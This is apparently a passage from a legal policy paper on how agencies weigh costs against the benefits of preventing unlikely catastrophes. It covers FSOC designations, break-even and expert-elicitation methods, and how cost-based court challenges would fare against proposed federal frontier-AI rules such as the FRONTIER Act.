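In November 2023 FSOC removed the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of a company's likelihood of distress, which it considered inappropriate obstacles. It relied on its reading of the Act and also gave practical reasons. Nobody can predict with any certainty when the next financial crisis will come or how bad it will be, and estimates of what past crises cost differ by trillions of dollars. One commenter cited a study that put the output lost in a recent crisis at 133 percent of a year's gross domestic product. Other commenters relied on a 2015 article in the *Yale Law Journal* by John Coates, a law professor who considers cost-benefit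 analysis unsuitable for rules meant to improve financial stability. FSOC concluded that the result of such an analysis would depend heavily on discretionary assumptions and would not help it decide. It also feared that publishing a finding that a company was likely to fall into distress could start a run on that company.

The fear of a run is a serious reason to keep a probability out of a public document, but not to avoid considering it in private. The argument from uncertainty is weaker. FSOC remarked in a footnote about AIG's compliance costs that $100 million to $150 million a year is orders of magnitude smaller than the likely cost of a financial crisis. That is already a rough but useful comparison of cost and benefit. If a crisis would cost $1 trillion, a designation costing $150 million a year pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a crisis by about 1 in 6,700. At $3 billion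 a year, it would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 330, which is much harder to believe of a single company. FSOC could have made this comparison for MetLife without predicting when the next crisis would come.

The 2023 guidance also gave FSOC a legal advantage. The third step in Collyer's reasoning depended on FSOC's earlier statement that it would assess vulnerability to distress. Once FSOC had said it would not consider the likelihood of distress and explained why, a company could no longer use the guidance to show that "risk" included the risk of its own failure.

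### The 2026 proposal

On 25 March 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose new guidance, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*. Under the proposal, FSOC would again designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. It would quantify what it reasonably could, using ranges, and assess the rest qualitatively. The costs would include harm to economic growth and the supply of credit, as well as the company's own expenses.

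FSOC would also assess how likely the company was to fall into distress, assuming a weak economy and a financial industry already under stress. It could use market prices, accounting models, or the history of similar companies that got into trouble. The assessment would help FSOC judge how much good a designation would do. FSOC would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, because the failure of financial companies is so hard to predict. This use of probability is sensible, because a company with a very small chance of failing could still qualify if its failure would be disastrous enough. FSOC says it wants to avoid missing cases "where probability-weighted harms are substantial".

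The higher threshold for a threat, severe damage to the economy, would by contrast make designation harder. *Back to the Future* (2026), a note from the law firm Debevoise, concludes that the proposal would have this effect and reduce the risk of designation for non-bank companies.

White House orders also required FSOC to analyse the costs and benefits of the proposal itself. FSOC concluded that the benefits would justify the costs but gave no dollar figures. It explained that financial stability policy is hard to quantify because it depends on "low-frequency tail events" (rare, extreme ones) and on how people react to the policy. This explanation is reasonable, and very similar to the one FSOC gave in 2023 for not analysing designations at all. A company facing designation would probably hold FSOC to a stricter standard than FSOC applied to its own proposal.

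The financial industry welcomed the change. ICI, the main association of fund companies, called it a much needed step in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Other trade groups, including the IAA, which represents investment advisers, objected that FSOC had abandoned its commitments to analyse costs and likelihood in 2023, and argued that designation should be a last resort. The main objection to the proposal is delay, as it was to the same requirements when FSOC dropped them in 2023. FSOC acknowledges that the proposal's principal cost is that the new steps may delay a designation that would have been the more effective response.

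If FSOC adopts the proposal, courts could enforce part of it even if they rejected Collyer's reading of the Act. FSOC describes the guidance as non-binding but accepts that it would have to acknowledge and explain any departure from it. A company designated without the promised analysis could then win on the ground that FSOC had departed from its guidance without explanation, as Collyer found it had done with the 2012 guidance. That ground is much more secure than her holding on cost.

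Comments on the proposed guidance closed on 14 May 2026. On 15 July, FSOC's members heard a summary of them and, according to U.S. Treasury (2026), would keep working towards a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), Treasury's account of their next meeting, covers household finances, bank supervision and FSOC's budget but not the guidance. FSOC appears not to have issued a final version by early December, which leaves the 2023 guidance in force and FSOC with no stated commitment to weigh the cost of designating a company.

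## Ways of valuing a catastrophe that has not happened, 2003 to 2026

FSOC defended its proposal by saying that rare, extreme events are hard to quantify. Courts sometimes accept this explanation, but an agency can usually offer more. It can calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for the rule's expected benefits to equal its costs, ask experts how likely the disaster is, or argue for guarding against the worst case without estimating its probability.

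### Break-even analysis

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, took up the problem soon after the attacks of 2001. In February 2003, its *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* invited comments on how agencies should analyse emerging risks and homeland-security rules. That September, OMB issued Circular A-4, its instructions on cost-benefit analysis, which recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot value an important benefit.

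Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and helps prevent a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of damage. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, which is the cost divided by the damage. No rule removes a danger completely, so the starting risk must be higher than that. If this rule removes a tenth of the risk, the starting risk must be at least 0.4 percent a year. A risk of 0.4 percent means one catastrophe every 250 years on average, and about a one-in-three chance of at least one in a century. In general, the starting risk must be at least the yearly cost divided by the product of the damage and the share of the risk that the rule removes.

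| Change to the example | Cut in yearly risk needed (percentage points) | Starting yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| Rule costs $10 billion a year | 0.2 | 2% |
| Catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 0.2 | 2% |
| Catastrophe costs $50 trillion | 0.004 | 0.04% |
| Rule removes half the risk | 0.04 | 0.08% |
| Rule removes a hundredth of the risk | 0.04 | 4% |
| Rule also brings $1.5 billion a year in ordinary benefits | 0.01 | 0.1% |

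An agency can usually support the cost figure with firms' own data, and it can build the damage figure from a description of how the disaster would unfold. The share of the risk that the rule would remove is often the weakest input. If an agency assumes 50% and a court thinks 1% is more realistic, the starting risk needed to justify the rule rises fiftyfold. Ordinary benefits help a great deal, because preventing the catastrophe then has to justify only the remaining cost.

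Break-even analysis suits security rules because an agency can estimate the cost of scanners and guards but has few past attacks from which to estimate the likelihood of another. The Transportation Security Administration used it in 2016 to support the use of body scanners at airports, calculating how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack for their benefits to equal their cost.

Pandemics are an example with at least some historical record. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, the country should be willing to spend up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the current yearly chance at about 1 percent, because roughly one pandemic that bad occurs per century, so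 the measures would have to remove a fifth of the risk. They think the country could easily do this for less than $32 billion a year. But one event in a hundred years is weak evidence of the yearly chance. By a conventional 95 percent test, it is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 0.03 percent to 5.6 percent, and at the lower end the entire risk would be less than 0.2 percentage points.

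Break-even analysis also does not justify a rule by itself, because the agency must still explain why the risk is above the threshold. In the seatbelt case, Justice White did not require proof that the rise in belt use would miss its break-even level, but he did require NHTSA to reason from the facts it had. Likewise, an agency that published only the 0.4 percent figure would still have to explain whether the true figure is probably higher or lower.

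Masur and Posner's argument about unquantified benefits implies that an agency adopting the $2 billion rule has judged that the rule cuts the yearly risk by at least 0.04 percentage points, and that the agency should publish the estimate behind that judgment. The agency may not need a single figure, because "probably above 0.4 percent" is enough to justify the rule and is much easier to defend than "1.3 percent".

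*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) shows when a range of estimates is enough to decide whether to adopt a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should go ahead even if it cannot say which part of the range is most likely. In the $2 billion example, where the threshold is a risk of 0.4 percent a year, a risk known to lie between 0.5 and 5 percent would justify the rule at every point in the range. A range of 0.1 to 1 percent would not settle the question, because the threshold falls inside it.

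### Expert estimates and scenarios

To estimate a risk, an agency can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. The organisers first define the event precisely, such as an accident within the next ten years that kills at least 10,000 people. Each expert studies the same evidence and gives a best estimate and a range. The organisers may also test the experts on questions with known answers to see who is overconfident. In the Delphi method, which Circular A-4 mentions, they show the experts the group's anonymous answers and let them revise their own. Finally, the organisers combine the results.

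Estimates of a catastrophe's probability can vary widely. One estimate that Shulman and Thornley collect puts the yearly chance that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.02 to 0.5 percent, a 25-fold range. If a rule needed a starting risk of 0.4 percent, such a range would not establish whether the risk was high enough.

How an agency combines experts' answers can also decide the outcome. Suppose nine experts put a yearly risk at 0.01 percent and a tenth puts it at 5 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, far below the threshold in the example, but the average is about 0.51 percent, which is above it. Expected-value reasoning supports using the average, since the tenth expert might be right. A challenger would reply that the $2 billion rule depended on one person's opinion. The agency should therefore choose its method before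 it sees the answers, explain the choice, and publish the individual answers.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law and AI, answers a more basic objection. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that probabilities elicited from people in this way may lack "any credible epistemic warrant". The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of a political scientist who could certainly name the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number. Phillips-Robins replies that an official who must choose a policy, even if the choice is to do nothing, relies on some probability whether or not anyone writes it down. The paper argues that the remedy for biased human judgment is to make better estimates, because rules of thumb that avoid numbers are exposed to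 the same biases.

This reply is persuasive about the decision an official faces but less so about the record a judge reads. Officials must act on some estimate of the odds, but that does not show that their estimate is good, and for an unprecedented event nobody can check the experts against past results. Still, an expert elicitation would probably survive ordinary review if the agency handled it openly. The benzene plurality let OSHA make protective assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and a panel's reasons are evidence of that support. The agency would have to publish the panel's work with the proposal, since the SEC lost its second mutual-fund case by relying on material it had not opened to comment. It would also have to explain why it did not follow the dissenting experts, because the court in *Business Roundtable* gave the SEC little room to discount contrary studies.

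An agency can also set out scenarios, as the Ninth Circuit wanted for an attack on stored nuclear fuel, and estimate the damage in each. If the damage in three scenarios came to $500 billion, $5 trillion and $50 trillion, the $2 billion rule would have to cut the yearly risk by 0.4, 0.04 or 0.004 percentage points to break even. A hundredfold range lets officials pick the scenario that gives the result they want. They should at least use the same scenarios for costs and benefits. The SEC lost in court partly because it assumed heavy use of its proxy rule when estimating benefits and light use when estimating costs.

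### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

Expected value becomes unreliable if extreme outcomes are not rare enough. Adult height has thin tails, meaning that extremes quickly become almost impossible, so nobody is nine feet tall. Changes in share prices have fat tails, meaning that extremes are more common. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the American stock market between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 percent. If returns had followed the bell curve that fits height, the largest rise would have been about 16 percent.

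The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that a fat tail can make the expected loss from a catastrophe unlimited. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, starts from the idea that a dollar matters more to people who have less. In one standard formula, welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level. Welfare is −1 today, −2 if consumption halves, −4 if it falls to a quarter and −8 if it falls to an eighth. Compared with today, the losses from successive halvings are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, roughly doubling with each further halving.

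If consumption halves with probability p, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before, the expected loss is p × (1 + 3/2 + 7/4 + 15/8 + …). The terms rise toward 2, so the total grows without limit however small p is. If each further halving is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the expected loss is p × (1 + 3/4 + 7/16 + 15/64 + …), which adds up to about 2.7p. Whether the total is finite depends on how fast the probabilities fall, which nobody can observe for disasters that have never happened. Weitzman added that limited data can itself create a fat tail, because an analyst who is unsure how widely outcomes vary must allow for the possibility that they vary enormously.

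He applied this to the climate. As Phillips-Robins explains, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a 90 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of warming above five degrees. There is little chance of exceeding six degrees if the probability distribution has a thin tail, but the chance of exceeding ten degrees is above 1 percent if the tail is fat.

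The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the worst possible outcome has a finite value, however terrible, the expected loss is finite too. The second condition is hard to accept, since people take small risks of death every day for modest rewards. But Phillips-Robins points out that once an analyst limits the loss, the answer depends heavily on the limit chosen. The judge and scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum cost for human extinction. At that value, the $2 billion rule would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 300,000, and at ten times that value, a cut of 1 in 3 million would be enough.

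No evidence could distinguish such small changes from zero, and the same arithmetic would support almost any precaution. Posner's own example was a suggestion that particle accelerators might create matter that would destroy the Earth. Phillips-Robins is therefore more suspicious of an estimate when the benefit it claims is very large, and would require an agency to make a plausible case in words as well.

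A court would almost certainly reject a rule that rested on an infinite expected loss, because the agency could not use that reasoning to explain why it chose this rule over a stricter one. Weitzman's work is more useful as a reason to distrust a reassuring average. An agency could cite it to explain why it reported the most severe outcomes separately, and why the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about them.

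### Guarding against the worst case

Some writers would set probabilities aside altogether. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between one option that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

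Gardiner follows John Rawls in limiting the rule to cases that meet three conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra gains from the riskier option, and that option could have an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Sunstein takes the argument seriously because he thinks nobody can assign probabilities to some dangers, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. He doubts, for instance, that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10 and 60 percent as the chance that artificial intelligence will do horrific harm within fifty years.

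Sunstein considers four objections. The first is that the rule is trivial, because it is obviously right when a precaution costs almost nothing, but real precautions seldom cost so little. The second is that the rule assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this because the objection relies on probabilities that the chooser does not have. He also rejects a third objection, associated with Milton Friedman, that true uncertainty does not exist because people's choices always reveal the odds they have in mind. He writes that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers reveal odds in the same sense, yet the dogs can still face uncertainty. The objection he finds strongest is that regulators rarely know nothing about a risk. They can often say, for example, that it lies between 1 and 5 percent.

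Maximin can also be ruinously expensive. A society that paid to eliminate each of many possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious harms that were 90 percent likely. In another of his examples, banning a technology avoids a worst case of losing $10 million a year but gives up a best case of gaining $2 billion a year. Maximin supports the ban, which seems plainly wrong.

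Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by preventing it. He concludes that when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, strong precautions are reasonable even if some prove excessive. Phillips-Robins is less sympathetic to maximin, arguing that it cannot guide an official facing a pandemic because no available policy eliminates the worst case, and it offers no way to choose among the many policies that only reduce it.

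The bare maximin rule would be hard to defend in court wherever cost is relevant, because *Michigan* requires an agency to consider what a regulation gives up and maximin ignores that. Sunstein's version fares better because his second question is about cost. An agency could compare a severe, credible harm with a bearable cost without giving a probability, much as EPA did in its 2016 mercury finding. This would be harder in the Fifth Circuit, since Judge Smith wanted proof of a genuine problem and Judge Elrod wanted benefits that reasonably outweigh costs.

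### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis at its largest scale

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do not need special rules for catastrophe, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates, mostly by the philosopher Toby Ord, they derive a 17 percent chance of one in the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They list measures such as vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total.

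Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the preferred cut of 0.5 percentage points, the department's central figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

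Most of these choices are cautious, and the calculation leaves out lives saved abroad and smaller disasters avoided. The weakest assumption is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the paper's most cautious assumptions, they break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error, but not much. If the risk per decade were a tenth of the paper's estimate and the measures still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion, far below the $400 billion cost. The paper supports the 0.1-point figure mainly by asking readers to imagine many worlds consistent with present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. It acknowledges that a full defence would need more detail.

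That calculation may be enough for Congress, which can fund a programme without proving its benefits to a judge, but an agency imposing $400 billion of costs on private firms would need separate evidence for each measure, as EPA learned when the Fifth Circuit examined its asbestos ban product by product. Still, the calculation undermines the common assumption that putting numbers on a catastrophe must weaken the case for regulating it.

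### White House instructions

OMB issued a revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies, on 9 November 2023, but later had to restore the earlier instructions. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the revision lowered the discount rate to 2 percent, gave guidance on analysing who gains and who loses, and set out when agencies could count effects outside the United States. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023).

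President Trump issued Executive Order 14192 thirty days after the second of those dates. Section 6 directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003, which agencies follow in 2026 (White House 2025). The change matters most for distant disasters. A $5 trillion loss fifty years from now is worth about $1.9 trillion today at 2 percent, $1.1 trillion at 3 percent and $170 billion at 7 percent. The 2003 version uses the two higher rates, though it lets agencies also test a lower one where a rule affects future generations. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026), written by one of the peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports an update, with some caveats.

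The reinstated circular keeps break-even analysis. It also calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion, so an agency proposing the $2 billion rule would have to give OIRA more than a break-even threshold. Order 14192 adds requirements that apply regardless of a rule's estimated benefits. An agency must identify ten existing rules or guidance documents to repeal for each new one, and OMB caps the total cost each agency may add. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of all new rules, after repeals, had to be significantly below zero, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes “10-to-1” Deregulation Rule*.

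A second order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), requires agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are. Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science* quotes the order's limit on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios". Agencies should rely on these only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the action. An unlikely catastrophe should count as pertinent to a rule written to prevent it, but officials hostile to the rule could read the order as excluding it.

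To support this policy, the order cites a D.C. Circuit ruling on the Maine lobster fishery. According to the White House, the court overturned an agency's opinion because the agency's decision to seek out the worst case had skewed its approach to the evidence. An agency can reduce that danger by presenting the worst case alongside milder ones and explaining why it considers each more or less likely, instead of basing its main estimate on the worst case.

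The administration applied similar thinking to climate change in August 2026, when it proposed amending a 2023 federal climate assessment. *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin 2026) reports that the administration told agencies not to present the worst-case scenario as a likely outcome, a baseline, or even "policy-relevant". The proposal followed a statement by UN scientists that a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible. California's attorney general opposed it, complaining in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* that the notice did not identify who had prepared and reviewed it. Most of the instruction is sound, because an extreme outcome is not a baseline. But telling agencies not to call the scenario "policy-relevant" goes too far as a general principle, because a very unlikely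 scenario can still be relevant to policy if the harm is large enough, as any break-even calculation shows.

None of these documents explains in detail how an agency should analyse an unprecedented catastrophe. In 2022 Phillips-Robins drafted an amendment to Circular A-4 that would have agencies start with numbers, allow for fat tails, and add a full justification in words wherever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He also proposed principles under which agencies would not ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold, and an executive order requiring them to send OIRA a yearly plan on catastrophic risks, with expert estimates of probability and damage. Courts could not enforce such a circular directly, but an agency that followed it could show a judge that it had used a published method rather than one invented to defend a particular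 rule.

In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, also published by the Institute, Livermore (2022) thinks the larger problem is that agencies fail to act at all. OIRA reviews the rules that agencies choose to write, and courts review the ones that opponents challenge, so cost-benefit analysis seldom prompts agencies to write good rules, though it can stop bad ones. Judges generally will not call an agency arbitrary for neglecting a more valuable rule on another subject. Livermore proposes that OIRA, with extra staff, search across the government for catastrophic risks that agencies could reduce at a justified cost, take public comments, and recommend new rules, research funding or legislation. OIRA set a precedent under President George W. Bush by sending agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to consider rules its own analysis supported.

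## A cost challenge to a federal rule on frontier AI

Federal policy on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, is a current example of the inaction that worries Livermore. By early December 2026 the federal government had asked developers to cooperate on safety, but bills that would require it had stalled in Congress. Developers therefore have no general federal safety rule to challenge, but the pending bills and the earlier cases give a fair idea of how a challenge based on cost would go.

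### What exists to be challenged

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the framework lets a developer ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

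A lawsuit over the cost of this arrangement would probably fail before a court considered the costs. The APA generally lets courts review only final agency action, meaning a decision with legal consequences, and a voluntary review has no legal consequences for a developer that declines it. A finding that a model is "covered" might hurt its developer, for instance if customers took it as a warning. But officials make that finding in a classified process without a defined standard, so Wilson Sonsini concludes that participating developers have limited ability to challenge it.

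On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord would complicate any later rule because it changes the baseline against which the rule's costs and benefits are measured. If companies already pay for outside audits, a rule requiring them would add little cost or benefit. An agency that left out the cost of those audits because companies had already accepted it could not count their benefits either.

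In a policy framework earlier in 2026, the White House urged Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. In June, members of Congress nevertheless circulated a draft Great American AI Act. It would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose model testing is voluntary, a statutory basis and $100 million a year. The draft also provided for independent organisations to verify developers' safety work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

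On 23 July a bipartisan group introduced a separate bill on frontier models. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) says the group developed it as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees. In August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

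Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Members of that Congress want to regulate AI, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that their legislation would have to survive a presidential veto.

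### Cost and judicial review in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is the most useful guide to what a challenger might face. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write rules through notice and comment, so courts would presumably review them under *State Farm*. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

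This definition compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, so it doesn't test whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year and carries an expected catastrophic harm of $60 billion a year. The model passes, even if a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would strongly favour the safeguard, which would prevent $30 billion of expected harm.

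The bill's rulemaking section has no general requirement to weigh a rule's cost. It does require the Under Secretary to consider the effect on developers when raising the thresholds that decide which of them the Act covers. It also requires a yearly review of the rules on developers' safety frameworks, with whatever updates the Under Secretary thinks "necessary or appropriate". Because that phrase is almost the same as the one in *Michigan*, a developer would argue that it requires the Under Secretary to consider cost. In the Fifth Circuit, the developer could add that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. A challenger would also quote the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

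The timetable may cause more trouble than the wording. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which model changes trigger new duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists several other tasks for the same officials, such as granting licences and reviewing incident reports. Developers' frameworks and first audits would not be due until a year after enactment, so the agency would have to estimate costs and benefits before it had seen the best evidence of either. It could revise the estimates in the yearly review, and the Eleventh Circuit's decision on the stock-trading database suggests that it should.

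The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in specified ways, to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it, and a court could set it aside if it was arbitrary and capricious.

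None of the emergency provisions mentions cost. Challenges would have to go to the federal trial court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit, which has read *Michigan* narrowly, so the Secretary would have a good argument that cost is irrelevant. But because the bill lets the Secretary limit an order to certain uses or users, a court could still ask under *State Farm* why the Secretary had stopped a model altogether when a narrower order might have been enough. The requirement to sue in Washington applies only to emergency orders, so developers could probably challenge the agency's ordinary rules in the Fifth Circuit.

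### Routes around ordinary review

An administration that feared a cost challenge might use an existing statute that limits judicial review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes furthest, because it exempts export controls from the APA's requirements for both rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still claim that a control violates the Constitution or that the agency plainly exceeded its powers. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

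The Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule under this statute in January 2025. The rule required licences to send advanced AI chips to much of the world and controlled exports of the most capable closed models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some foreign data centres could receive large numbers of chips only if they met strict security standards. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly attacked the rule, but it could not ask a court to apply *State Farm* to the department's view of the costs. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

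Export controls are a poor way to require safety tests at home, because they reach only transfers abroad or to foreign nationals. The Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, has a wider domestic reach but gives rules less protection from court review. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers of very large models to report the results of safety tests, an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The Act exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures, and normally requires at least 30 days for public comment instead, but it does not exempt them from the APA's chapter on judicial review. A developer resisting a similar demand could therefore still argue that it was arbitrary.

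The FRONTIER Act would close both routes when the government's reason for acting is an imminent catastrophic risk. Any federal official, including the President, could then restrict a frontier model only through the Act's emergency power. An administration could still defend an export control on other grounds, such as foreign policy, but a developer could sue if the feared catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for it.

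### One designation under three statutes

Suppose Congress passes a shorter law that lets an agency designate an AI model as a catastrophic risk, and the agency designates one. The developer must let outside experts test each new version before release, and must protect the model's weights against theft. These requirements cost $200 million a year. Testing also delays one release a year by two months, which costs users another $2 billion in lost benefits. The agency fears that the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack on the power grid that would do $1 trillion of damage. No such attack has happened.

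If the statute authorises duties "requisite to protect public safety", the $2.2 billion is probably irrelevant, because the phrase closely follows the one in *Whitman*. The agency may still have to prepare a cost-benefit analysis for OIRA, but it should not base its decision on that analysis. In its record, the agency must explain how the model could contribute to the attack, what it would add to the tools attackers already have, and how testing and security would reduce the danger.

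The developer would attack those findings, much as the oil industry attacked OSHA's findings on benzene. It could also cite Scalia's reading of "requisite" as no more than necessary and argue that securing the weights would be enough. The agency would have less room for caution than EPA has, because the Clean Air Act adds "an adequate margin of safety" and this statute does not. The developer might also argue that cost counts, since the Court in *Whitman* read the "requisite" phrase as part of a long and detailed Act. A judge would decide whether cost counts without deferring to the agency, so Congress would be wise to exclude it expressly.

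The statute might copy Dodd-Frank and end its list of factors with any other "risk-related factors" the agency deems "appropriate". Collyer read similar words to require FSOC to consider cost, but no appeals court has ruled on her reading. The agency could avoid the dispute by writing a few pages that state the $200 million, give a range for the cost of delay, and explain why it thinks the danger is serious enough to justify both. It would not have to put a dollar value on the danger.

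If the agency had addressed cost, a developer would probably search the agency's guidance for a commitment it had not kept, such as one to assess how likely an attack is. The developer would also cite Collyer's remark that a summary of exposures does not predict losses, since a list of a model's alarming abilities does not predict harm either. The agency would need to describe who might use those abilities, which defences would have to fail and what damage would follow.

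The agency's task would be hardest if it could designate a model only when the "benefits justify the costs". It would have to estimate the costs of both compliance and delay, exclude whatever the developer already does under the September accord, and compare the rule's duties with milder ones. On the figures above, the duties break even if they cut the yearly chance of the attack by 0.22 percentage points. If they remove a fifth of the risk, they break even only if that chance is at least 1.1 percent to begin with. If experts could test the model during development without delaying release, the cost would fall to $200 million and the required starting chance to 0.1 percent. A challenger would therefore ask why the agency had not considered that option. NHTSA lost the airbag case largely because it had overlooked an alternative in a similar way.

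The agency would also have to specify which disaster it hopes to prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, damage just above $1 billion counts as catastrophic. Even if the duties were certain to prevent one such incident every year, the benefit would be less than half of their $2.2 billion cost. The case for them therefore rests on much larger disasters, for which there is the least evidence. The word "justify" leaves the agency some room to rely on harms it cannot price, but in the asbestos case the Fifth Circuit refused to let EPA use unquantified benefits to justify any cost, however high.

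### Could the duties make AI more dangerous?

Collyer thought the cost of designation might make MetLife more likely to fail, and so increase the risk that FSOC wanted to reduce. This argument doesn't carry over directly to an AI developer, because regulators fear an insurer's insolvency itself, while a developer's financial losses don't cause a cyberattack. At most, a developer short of cash might cut safety work that no rule requires.

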